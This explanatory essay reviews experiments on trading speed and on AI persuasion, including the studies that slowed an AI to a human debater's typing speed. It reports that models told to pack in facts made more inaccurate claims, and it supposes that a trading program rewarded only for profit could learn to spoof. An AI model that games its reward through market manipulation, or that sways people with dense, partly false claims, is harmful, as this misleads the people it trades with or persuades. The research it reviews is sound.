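Dave Cliff and his colleagues at the University of Bristol slowed trading programs down to see how people would fare against them, which records of real markets cannot show. *Too Fast Too Furious*, by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, describes seven sessions held in 2011 with 42 postgraduate students who had no trading experience. In each 20-minute session, six students and six programs traded in one market, with three buyers and three sellers in each group.

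The researchers gave every trader private limits, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. If a buyer with a limit of 220 pays 205 to a seller with a limit of 180, the buyer earns 15 and the seller 25. Efficiency is the profit each trader earned divided by the profit available to that trader at the price that balances supply and demand, averaged over all the traders:

E = (1/n) × Σ (profit earned ÷ profit available)

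In three sessions the programs acted every tenth of a second, and in four sessions every ten seconds.

| Efficiency | Programs acting every 0.1 seconds | Programs acting every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.906 | 0.963 |
| Programs | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| Whole market | 0.936 | 0.960 |

People did clearly worse against the fast programs, but the programs' small gain could easily have been luck. Nobody had designed the programs to deceive. Cartlidge and colleagues suspected that people were either confused by quotes that briefly appeared in the order book or missed them. But there were only seven sessions. There are 35 ways to choose three sessions out of seven, so even if every fast session did worse than every slow one, luck alone would produce that pattern one time in 35, or 2.9% of the time. This is the significance level they reported for the whole market.

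The result did not hold up well when Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, compared it with 23 later sessions in which programs acted every 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. Market efficiency was between 0.981 and 0.984 at every speed. They blame the difference mainly on a bug in the 2011 programs, which accepted the other side's price whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer was below 15%. With a bid of 190 and an offer of 215, a buying program would pay 215 at once instead of trying 195. The later programs did this only when the gap was below 1%.

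The bug seems to have hurt people only when the programs were fast. Cartlidge and Cliff think that people trading at a similar pace can dampen a program's mistakes, but that the whole market follows fast programs. They compare this to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that accidentally released old test code in 2012. Its software made four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and lost $440 million. Although 45 minutes is a long time for a person to react, it was evidently too short to find and stop the fault.

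Speed had a more consistent effect on who traded with whom. With equal numbers of people and programs, chance alone would make about half of all trades between a person and a program. When the programs acted every tenth of a second, people traded more with people and programs more with programs. When they acted every second or slower, the split was close to chance. The UK's Government Office for Science describes a speed above which people can't take part at all, but people in the Bristol laboratory still took part, though they traded less with the programs.

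*Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study of unevenly matched markets, found a similar separation in its evenly matched markets, but only with the faster programs. These markets had three people and three programs on each side, with eight sessions at each speed. Trades between people and programs made up 48% of all trades when the programs acted about every five seconds, and 36% when they acted about every second. Efficiency stayed above 98% at both speeds. When six fast programs sold to six human buyers, the programs cut their prices so hastily that the people got 84% of the gains. But the fast programs also responded to rejected offers, which the slow ones ignored, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

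Bao and colleagues' survey of such experiments reports that speed has mixed effects and that research on manipulation is scarce. It describes two experiments by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a program bought shares to push up the price and then sold them, pausing a few seconds between trades. The program distorted prices when the shares' true value was low but generally not when it was higher, and it usually lost money in the first experiment. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, found that people also trade differently when they expect programs to be present, with smaller price bubbles.

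### Pauses, delays and batches

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The best-known success is the E-mini's five-second pause, after which prices immediately stopped falling. But this was a single event, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were so low. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause more likely helped by interrupting the selling and giving buyers' orders time to collect. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading. Chesterman doubts that circuit breakers can solve all the problems of fast systems, and one triggered by market prices might well not trigger when a single firm is losing money, as Knight Capital did.

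A speed bump delays orders on their way to the exchange. In late 2016 a US exchange began to send orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which added 350 microseconds. Such a delay helps slower traders only if some actions are exempt from it, because the fastest trader would still arrive first if everything were delayed equally. Suppose the ferry dealer asks the exchange to keep her offer two pence above the going price elsewhere. If the exchange can update her offer immediately while the fast buyer's order is still in the cable, the new price will be in place when the order arrives. The delay is too short to help her read a headline, since the two seconds she needs for that are nearly 6,000 times as long. Cartlidge and Cliff wrote that the effect of this delay on the market as a whole was unknown.

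Frequent batch auctions remove most of the reward for being first. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. Suppose three programs read the ferry company's announcement within the same interval and each bids for all 500 of the dealer's shares, at £10.19, £10.18 and £10.15. The highest bidder gets the shares for about £10.18, just enough to outbid the next program, so the dealer receives roughly £90 more than she would have at £10.00. She gains because the programs have to compete on price, even though she is as slow as before. If only one program had read the news in time, she would still have sold too cheaply.

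Cartlidge and Cliff listed deliberate delays and periodic matching among the remedies they still wanted to test. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment that indirectly supports slowing trade. In it, programs bought an asset where the price was low and sold a near-identical one where the price was higher. A delayed version improved the market about as much as the fast version did but earned only a fraction of the profit. In that market, most of what the program gained from speed did not benefit anyone else. All these remedies work on a much shorter timescale than the days that some laws give consumers to reconsider a purchase.

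### Programs that learn to spoof

Sarao decided to spoof and used programs to help him, but a program that learns from its own results might start spoofing without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a firm trains a trading program and rewards it only for profit. During training, the program sometimes posts large sell orders and cancels them, and when it does this just before buying, it pays a little less. Training strengthens whatever tends to come before a profit, so the program does this more often, even if nobody at the firm asked for it or noticed.

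Michael Wellman, a professor at the University of Michigan, expects people who already manipulate markets to adopt the latest tools. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, he calls this deliberate misuse "supercharged manipulation" and says it is likely. Manipulation that a program learned by itself would be harder to prosecute as spoofing, because Sarao's guilt depended on what he intended when he placed his orders. Klenk's account of manipulation, which is based on disregard for reasons, could still cover the firm using the program.

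### From prices to conversations

The ferry dealer lost because she had agreed to sell before she knew who would buy or when. In most conversations, by contrast, a chatbot can reply in seconds but must wait for the person to read the reply and agree, and she can take until tomorrow. People take the same risk as the dealer when they agree in advance, for example by telling an AI agent to accept any hotel room under £200. A faster seller could then act on the instruction before the person noticed that it no longer suited her.

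Spoofing does not require a speed advantage. A letting agent who falsely tells a couple that two other people are viewing the flat at six o'clock is inventing demand, much as Sarao invented supply. The couple could ask for a week to think it over and still not know whether the other two existed.

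## Nineteen language models and the effect of packing in claims

A chatbot has to wait for people to read and answer, but it can give them a lot to read. Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes chatbots persuasive in three experiments, published together in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, from small ones that run on a laptop to the most advanced of the time. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because many took part more than once.

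Each model tried to persuade participants to agree with a political statement, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Some participants instead read a single 200-word message that one of the models had written. The message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. In a conversation, a model can respond to objections, but it can also write far more than 200 words, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than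 a generic one. Its studies were smaller, and a gap of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

### Size, training, tailoring and prompting

The researchers varied several features of the models and measured how many percentage points each one added.

| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
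| Sending the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |

The gain from size came mostly from open models, which the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Commercial models showed no clear trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation, so OpenAI's changes to the later stages of training mattered more than size.

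The drafting method is the closest these experiments come to testing thinking speed. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. A human debater could also write 12 drafts and choose one, but probably too slowly to keep the other person in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the method raised the effect of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the software had less to choose from. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

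To test tailoring, the models were given the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. No version added more than one point. Personal details may well be more useful in a negotiation, where a buyer who knows that a boat's seller has to move abroad by June also knows how long the seller can hold out.

Instructing the model to provide information was the most persuasive strategy, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simple prompt: moral reframing, which links a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

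### More claims and more errors

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. With the information prompt, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Over nine minutes, 25 claims is about one every 22 seconds, including the time the person spends reading and typing.

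On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. If that held throughout the range, going from 10 claims to 25 would add 4.5 points. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion among all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about prompts because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also make a model's replies longer or its tone more confident. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across the prompts was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

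Claim density seems to be rising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt with a newer model on 60 of the same political positions. It counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 across the *Science* experiments. The newer model is the most obvious reason, but the comparison was not controlled.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search grade the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, but the share fell when the researchers told the models to pack in facts. It fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

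The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and tailoring. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A participant in one of these 500 conversations therefore read about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

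The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also added no persuasion beyond what the total number of claims would predict. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

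A false claim could still persuade as well as a true one if the reader couldn't tell them apart. In their later comparison of AI with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The drafting method also comes close to manipulation on Klenk's account, because the software chose replies by their predicted effect, regardless of whether they gave the person good reasons. The method reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points in the open models. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised that share by about five points, so training on persuasive material does not always make a model less accurate.

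When the researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, depending on the conversation. An initial shift of nine points would thus have shrunk to between three and four.

### Voters in three countries

A companion study in *Nature*, led by Hause Lin, tested whether a model could change how people felt about candidates shortly before an election, which is a harder task. Participants talked to a model that argued for one candidate, and the researchers measured the shift in their preference on a 100-point scale. The model had instructions to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

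Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports a US sample of 2,306. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts were about four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale that runs from Trump to Harris still supports Trump.

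The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Smithsonian magazine puts the average shift at about ten points. According to Scientific American, about 1,500 people took part in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and many participants still felt the effect a month later. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that few facts about either were new to them, but the study did not test this.

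In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in the *Science* experiments because the researchers directly controlled whether the model used facts. Some of the facts were inaccurate, though. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The models might have more information, or more accurate information, about one side's case than the other's. It is also unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign, where voters are not paid to continue the conversation.

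### Learning facts or losing track of them

There are two main explanations for why presenting many claims persuades people. First, people may learn relevant facts. Someone who opposes a bus lane because she thinks it will hold up ambulances has a good reason to reconsider if she hears that ambulances can use it. Second, the claims may arrive faster than people can check them, so they stop looking for objections and go along with claims they would have rejected one at a time.

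Under both explanations, more claims should persuade more, and removing the facts should weaken the effect. The results from Canada and from the information prompt therefore fit either explanation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention two mechanisms that fall in between. A longer list is more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The first could be entirely honest, since a good teacher also tries several explanations, but the second would work just as well with bad arguments.

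Participants' own reports seem to support learning as the explanation for why their opinions changed. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the versions of the AI that people said taught them the most also tended to change their opinions the most, with a correlation of 0.87. But people can feel that they have learned something that is false. In the comparison with debaters, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

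Learning, whether real or only perceived, did not make people more likely to act. The correlation between reported learning and the effect on petition signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. The information prompt raised the share of people who signed a petition by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest effect of the eight strategies in that experiment, while a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Packing in claims about the issue therefore gives no clear advantage to a persuader who wants a signature or a payment.

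*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI then argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the AI used stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

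They also told the AI to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short version. After adjustment for initial belief, its effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger than the standard version's, so it probably lost little persuasive power, if any. If volume had been overwhelming people, the short version should have done worse.

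The result is stronger evidence against an effect of volume than against an effect of pace. The short version made fewer claims in total but had more per 100 words, about 3.0 compared with 2.1 in the long version, because the AI dropped much of its friendly talk and kept most of its evidence. Someone who reads 200 words a minute would have met about six claims a minute in the short version and four in the long one.

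A second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person's belief. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. One message can't wear anyone down over several rounds, but it may still contain more claims than the reader will check.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence also changed their views more than others did, as we would expect if people were weighing the arguments. But the researchers measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation, so some participants may have described themselves as open-minded because they had just changed their minds.

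Learning therefore seems to be the better explanation for how the AI changed people's minds about conspiracy theories. Its case was unusually easy, since the evidence against a faked moon landing is plentiful and mostly true. A contested question, such as the right level of income tax, may have far fewer decisive facts, and a model that has to supply 25 claims about it will have to include some weaker ones.

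### Fast talkers

Psychologists studied a similar question long before chatbots existed by playing people persuasive messages at different speeds. Listeners can't pause the speaker to think, so faster speech leaves them less time for counter-arguing, which means thinking of objections while listening.

In 1976 Norman Miller and colleagues had speakers deliver a message either quickly or slowly. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the studies in which fast speakers were more persuasive and seemed more credible. Speed may help by making speakers sound knowledgeable, whether or not it stops listeners from thinking. But speakers who try to talk faster may also change their pitch or volume, so speed might not have been the only difference.

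In 1991, Stephen Smith and David Shaffer compared how speaking pace affected messages that students agreed with and messages they disliked. The US had recently raised the legal drinking age to 21, and most students disliked the change. According to *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011), some students heard a case for keeping the limit at 21 and others a case against it, at a slow, medium or fast pace. Fast speech worked best and slow speech worst for the message they disliked. The order was reversed for the message they agreed with.

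Counter-arguing would explain both results. A student who hates the drinking age starts thinking of replies as soon as she hears someone defend it, and fast speech leaves her less time to do so. A student who hears his own opinion thinks of more reasons for it, and fast speech interrupts that too.

The quality of the arguments also matters. When Moore and colleagues sped up recordings in 1986, strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones became more persuasive. Smith and Shaffer found in 1995 that people distinguished less between strong and weak arguments at 220 words a minute than at 180. But the faster speech increased agreement only when the message was moderately relevant to the listener personally, not when it was highly relevant.

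These experiments mostly compared two speeds. Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range in six studies with 3,958 people, changing the speed of the recordings digitally without altering the rest of the voice. In the first study, 332 students heard strong or weak arguments at one of four speeds. Across the six studies, speeding up a slow voice made people think more carefully about the message, but beyond some point the benefit levelled off or reversed. A very slow speaker may bore or tire listeners, so slowing a message down does not always help them judge it.

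Guyer and colleagues cite several studies in which fast talkers had no general advantage. The mixed results fit together best if fast speech helps a persuader with a weak case or a hostile audience, and harms one whose arguments would survive scrutiny. An honest persuader with good evidence would then have a reason to slow down.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to a chatbot. Its text stays on the screen, so the reader, unlike a student listening to a tape, can go back to the third claim after reading the tenth, or open another window and look it up. But the participants in the *Science* experiments earned the same fee whether or not they checked anything, and many people reading a chatbot's replies at home may be no more inclined than they were to stop and check.

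### What would separate the explanations

The most direct test would keep the words the same and change only the time readers have. Suppose an AI argues that the town library should open on Sundays. Researchers could prepare a strong and a weak set of arguments, each with 20 claims, and show each set either all at once or with a pause after every claim. If people are learning facts and weighing them properly, the strong set should be more persuasive than the weak one by about the same margin at both speeds. If the claims are coming too fast for people to check, the pauses should weaken the effect of the weak set most, because readers would have time to notice its flaws.

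A second test could give half the participants a fact-checking tool and a day to use it. True claims should keep most of their effect, while false ones should lose much of theirs. Researchers could also ask people afterwards which claims they remember and why they believe them, which would be more informative than asking whether they learned a lot.

The persistence of the effect is weaker evidence of how carefully participants thought. Changes of opinion tend to fade sooner when people make them without much thought, so the 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect that survived for a month suggests that some participants had thought about what they read. But the *Science* experiments didn't compare GPT-4o with a slower version, and 60% of the effect might have survived if participants had thought more carefully.

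The *Science* experiments, the *Nature* study and *Just the Facts* varied which model people talked to, what it was told to do and how much it wrote, but not speed. People could always take as long as they liked to reply. A later experiment, in which an AI had to write at a human debater's pace and length, comes closer to testing throughput. The earlier evidence shows that a model can change more opinions by making more claims, including false ones that readers fail to notice, but not that it needs to make them quickly.

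## The experiment that slowed an AI to human typing speed

Until 2025, experiments that compared language models with human persuaders tended to find no clear difference in persuasiveness. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven such studies with 17,422 participants and found that the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead.

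The results varied more from study to study than chance would explain. Some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 results came from single written messages rather than conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed model, format and topic together, the models seemed to do much better in conversation. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and the researchers warn that 12 results are too few to separate so many influences.

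Two of the seven studies did find AI more persuasive than humans in conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4, when given personal details about the other person, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering quiz takers towards particular answers than people who earned money for doing so. Neither study showed how AI would compare with highly skilled persuaders.

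### Champions with prize money

Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of AI with expert persuaders in June 2026 and revised it in November. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, paid for the work. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered each experiment by filing their plan before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

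In the first three experiments, persuadees were randomly matched with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten British policy positions. The persuadees were not told whether their partner was a person. The two sides alternated for up to ten turns each, and the persuadee could leave after the second. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The AI was instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments with 19 models.

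The human persuaders had much more reason to try hard than most people in earlier studies.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
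| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 a conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 16 paid hours including coaching, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

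The tournament began with 1,154 people and ran for four rounds over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so they could pick the ones that suited them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

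For each conversation, debaters and tournament performers earned £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's, so someone who moved people two-thirds as far as the AI would get £10. This incentive makes it unlikely that the AI won because its opponents were not trying. World-class debaters beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by more than that.

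A group average could hide a few very skilled people. Each person held few conversations, about eight for the average layperson, so a high score might be luck. The researchers allowed for this by pulling each person's score towards their group's average. None of the 318 resulting estimates exceeded the AI's, and the best, for a coached debater, was four points below it. Without the adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI, but luck alone would have produced about 16 such scores if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

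The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out disagreeing, perhaps partly because people who already agree have little room to move. Of the people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

The debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote about 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose by one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

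### Ninety-two seconds a reply

In the first experiment, the debaters spent about 95 seconds on each reply and wrote 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Someone who reads 200 words a minute would need about 88 seconds to read the AI's reply and 16 seconds to read a debater's. So at each turn, the persuadee spent roughly a minute and a half either reading the AI's reply or waiting for a debater's before she could read it.

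In the second experiment, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write like a debater. The software held back each reply for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Limiting the length was harder because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore corrected each model once a day, using a formula for the length to request next:

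requested length = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose the model should average 51 words but has averaged 60 after 40% of its conversations. The next request is for (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the model's remaining replies average 45 words, its overall average will be 51. An individual reply could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

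The slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters.

| | Unrestricted AI | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | Fewer than 5 |
| Effect in points | About 13.8 | About 9.7 | 9.7 |

The difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). A small lead either way is possible, but a four-point lead is not plausible. The restrictions made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Persuadees stayed for about as many turns with the slowed AI as with the fast one, so the drop was not caused by people getting bored and leaving early.

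This experiment is the best evidence so far that some kind of speed makes an AI more persuasive. Persuadees were randomly assigned to the fast or the slowed version, and the models and policy positions were the same. The AI lost its margin over the champions under the restrictions, whereas an advantage based on flattery or deep insight into each person might have survived them.

The slowed AI still kept about 70% of its effect, and at a debater's pace it matched top competitive debaters who had received extra coaching. Its effect of 9.7 points was also about twice that of a random layperson, although the two figures come from different experiments. Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 462* that people can equal the AI if researchers place some "artificial constraints" on it. Hackenburg was more optimistic in an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026),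 calling the slowdown "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". The mitigation would be limited, because a campaign would still have a persuader of championship standard that could work around the clock.

The restrictions delayed the AI's replies and limited its throughput, but they didn't slow its thinking. A debater has to read the persuadee's message, think of a reply and type it within those 95 seconds. The AI could compose its reply as quickly as before, and the software only delayed sending it. The AI could also still draw on everything it had learned in training, and it made more than twice as many claims per conversation as the coached debaters did.

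### Counting claims

To find out why the AI did better, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees to rate their partners. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven points, and people found it more human. The restrictions seem to have mostly made the AI less informative. Such ratings can be misleading because people who have changed their minds may rate everything highly, but in that case all the ratings should have fallen together.

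The researchers then compared the number of fact-checkable claims with the effect on opinion in each human and AI condition. They used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between conditions. The pattern was about as strong when they looked only at the human groups or only at the versions of the AI.

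If the AI also had some other advantage, such as a better tone, it should have been more persuasive than a person who made the same number of claims. The researchers tested this by predicting each persuadee's final opinion from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. With the slowed AI left out, the difference between people and AI after allowing for claims was 0.9 points, small enough to be due to chance. With it included, the difference was an estimated 1.4 points in favour of people, with an interval that just reached zero.

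This makes claim density the leading explanation, but as in the 19-model experiments, the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. There were also only a few conditions, and a straight line can closely fit a few averages even when the cause is something else that rises with the number of claims.

The tie fits the explanation rather badly. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters fewer than five, yet they changed people's views equally. In the first experiment, an AI made 37 claims per conversation and the debaters about three, a difference of more than three doublings. The AI led by 4.6 points, or about 1.3 points per doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by nearly two points, slightly more than the interval allows. Perhaps the debaters chose their few facts better, or answered more directly what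 the persuadee had said. Part of the fast AI's lead may also have come from replying at once, which neither the slowed AI nor the debaters could do.

The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims predicted how far people changed their views about equally well. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants had little means of telling which kind they were talking to.

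Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, thinks the importance of facts is good news. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be talked into ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim. An AI with many facts on its side would then be persuading people with evidence rather than manipulating them.

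The argument works only if something punishes false claims. In an earlier essay, *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford himself describes a pessimistic possibility in which rival camps compete for facts, invent the ones they cannot find and try to corrupt the sources that models learn from. He doubts that facts would lose all their value, and journalists and opponents do expose some falsehoods in public life. But a 14-minute private conversation has no opponent, so the check he relies on would have to come from outside the conversation or from the company that built the model.

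This doesn't make the AI in the experiment a manipulator, because it was instructed to inform people and much of what it told them was true. But someone who wanted to deceive would find the same method useful, because the people being persuaded gave false claims about as much weight as true ones.

### Delay or length

The researchers limited the delay and the length together. The experiment therefore covered only two of the four possible combinations.

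| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No result | About 13.8 points |
| After about 92 seconds | About 9.7 points | No result |

If short immediate replies also moved people by about 9.7 points, and long delayed ones by 13.8, length would explain the whole difference. If those results were reversed, the AI's advantage would come from answering at once. Length and speed could also each contribute, or they might matter only in combination.

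Length is the simpler explanation. A reply of about 50 words has room for only a couple of facts, far fewer than a reply of 294 words. The two ratings that fell furthest, for argument strength and learning, are also the two that shorter replies would be most likely to lower.

Waiting 92 seconds for each reply, or nearly ten minutes over 6.4 turns, gives the persuadee time to think of objections, which might weaken the persuader's case. Her attention might also wander to another window, or she might suspect that her partner is struggling. But she might take a slow answer for a considered one, so a delay by itself might not make an AI less persuasive.

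In the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the conversation without slowing it down did not measurably weaken the effect, so the delay might explain some of the effect lost when the AI was slowed to human typing speed. But the slowed AI wrote only about 330 words in a whole conversation, which is a much deeper cut, and refuting a conspiracy theory may take fewer facts than supporting a policy.

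Testing the two missing combinations would settle most of this. The comparison between the fast and slowed AI had a standard error of about 0.7 points, so an experiment of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a two-point difference, which is half the reduction that the combined restrictions caused.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have already studied response timing in its own right. *The Effect of Response Timing in Negotiations* (Teichmann, 2025) is a doctoral dissertation, and *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026) is a master's thesis. But bargaining results and users' impressions are different outcomes from a change of opinion, so research on them can't replace a persuasion experiment that varies only the delay.

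The answer affects how strongly the experiment supports the argument that AI's speed makes it dangerous. If length explains the whole effect, a person could gain much of the same advantage without thinking fast. A campaign could write two hundred long, fact-filled answers in advance and have volunteers paste in whichever one fits. Those answers would be less tailored to each person than the AI's, but tailoring added little in the 19-model experiments.

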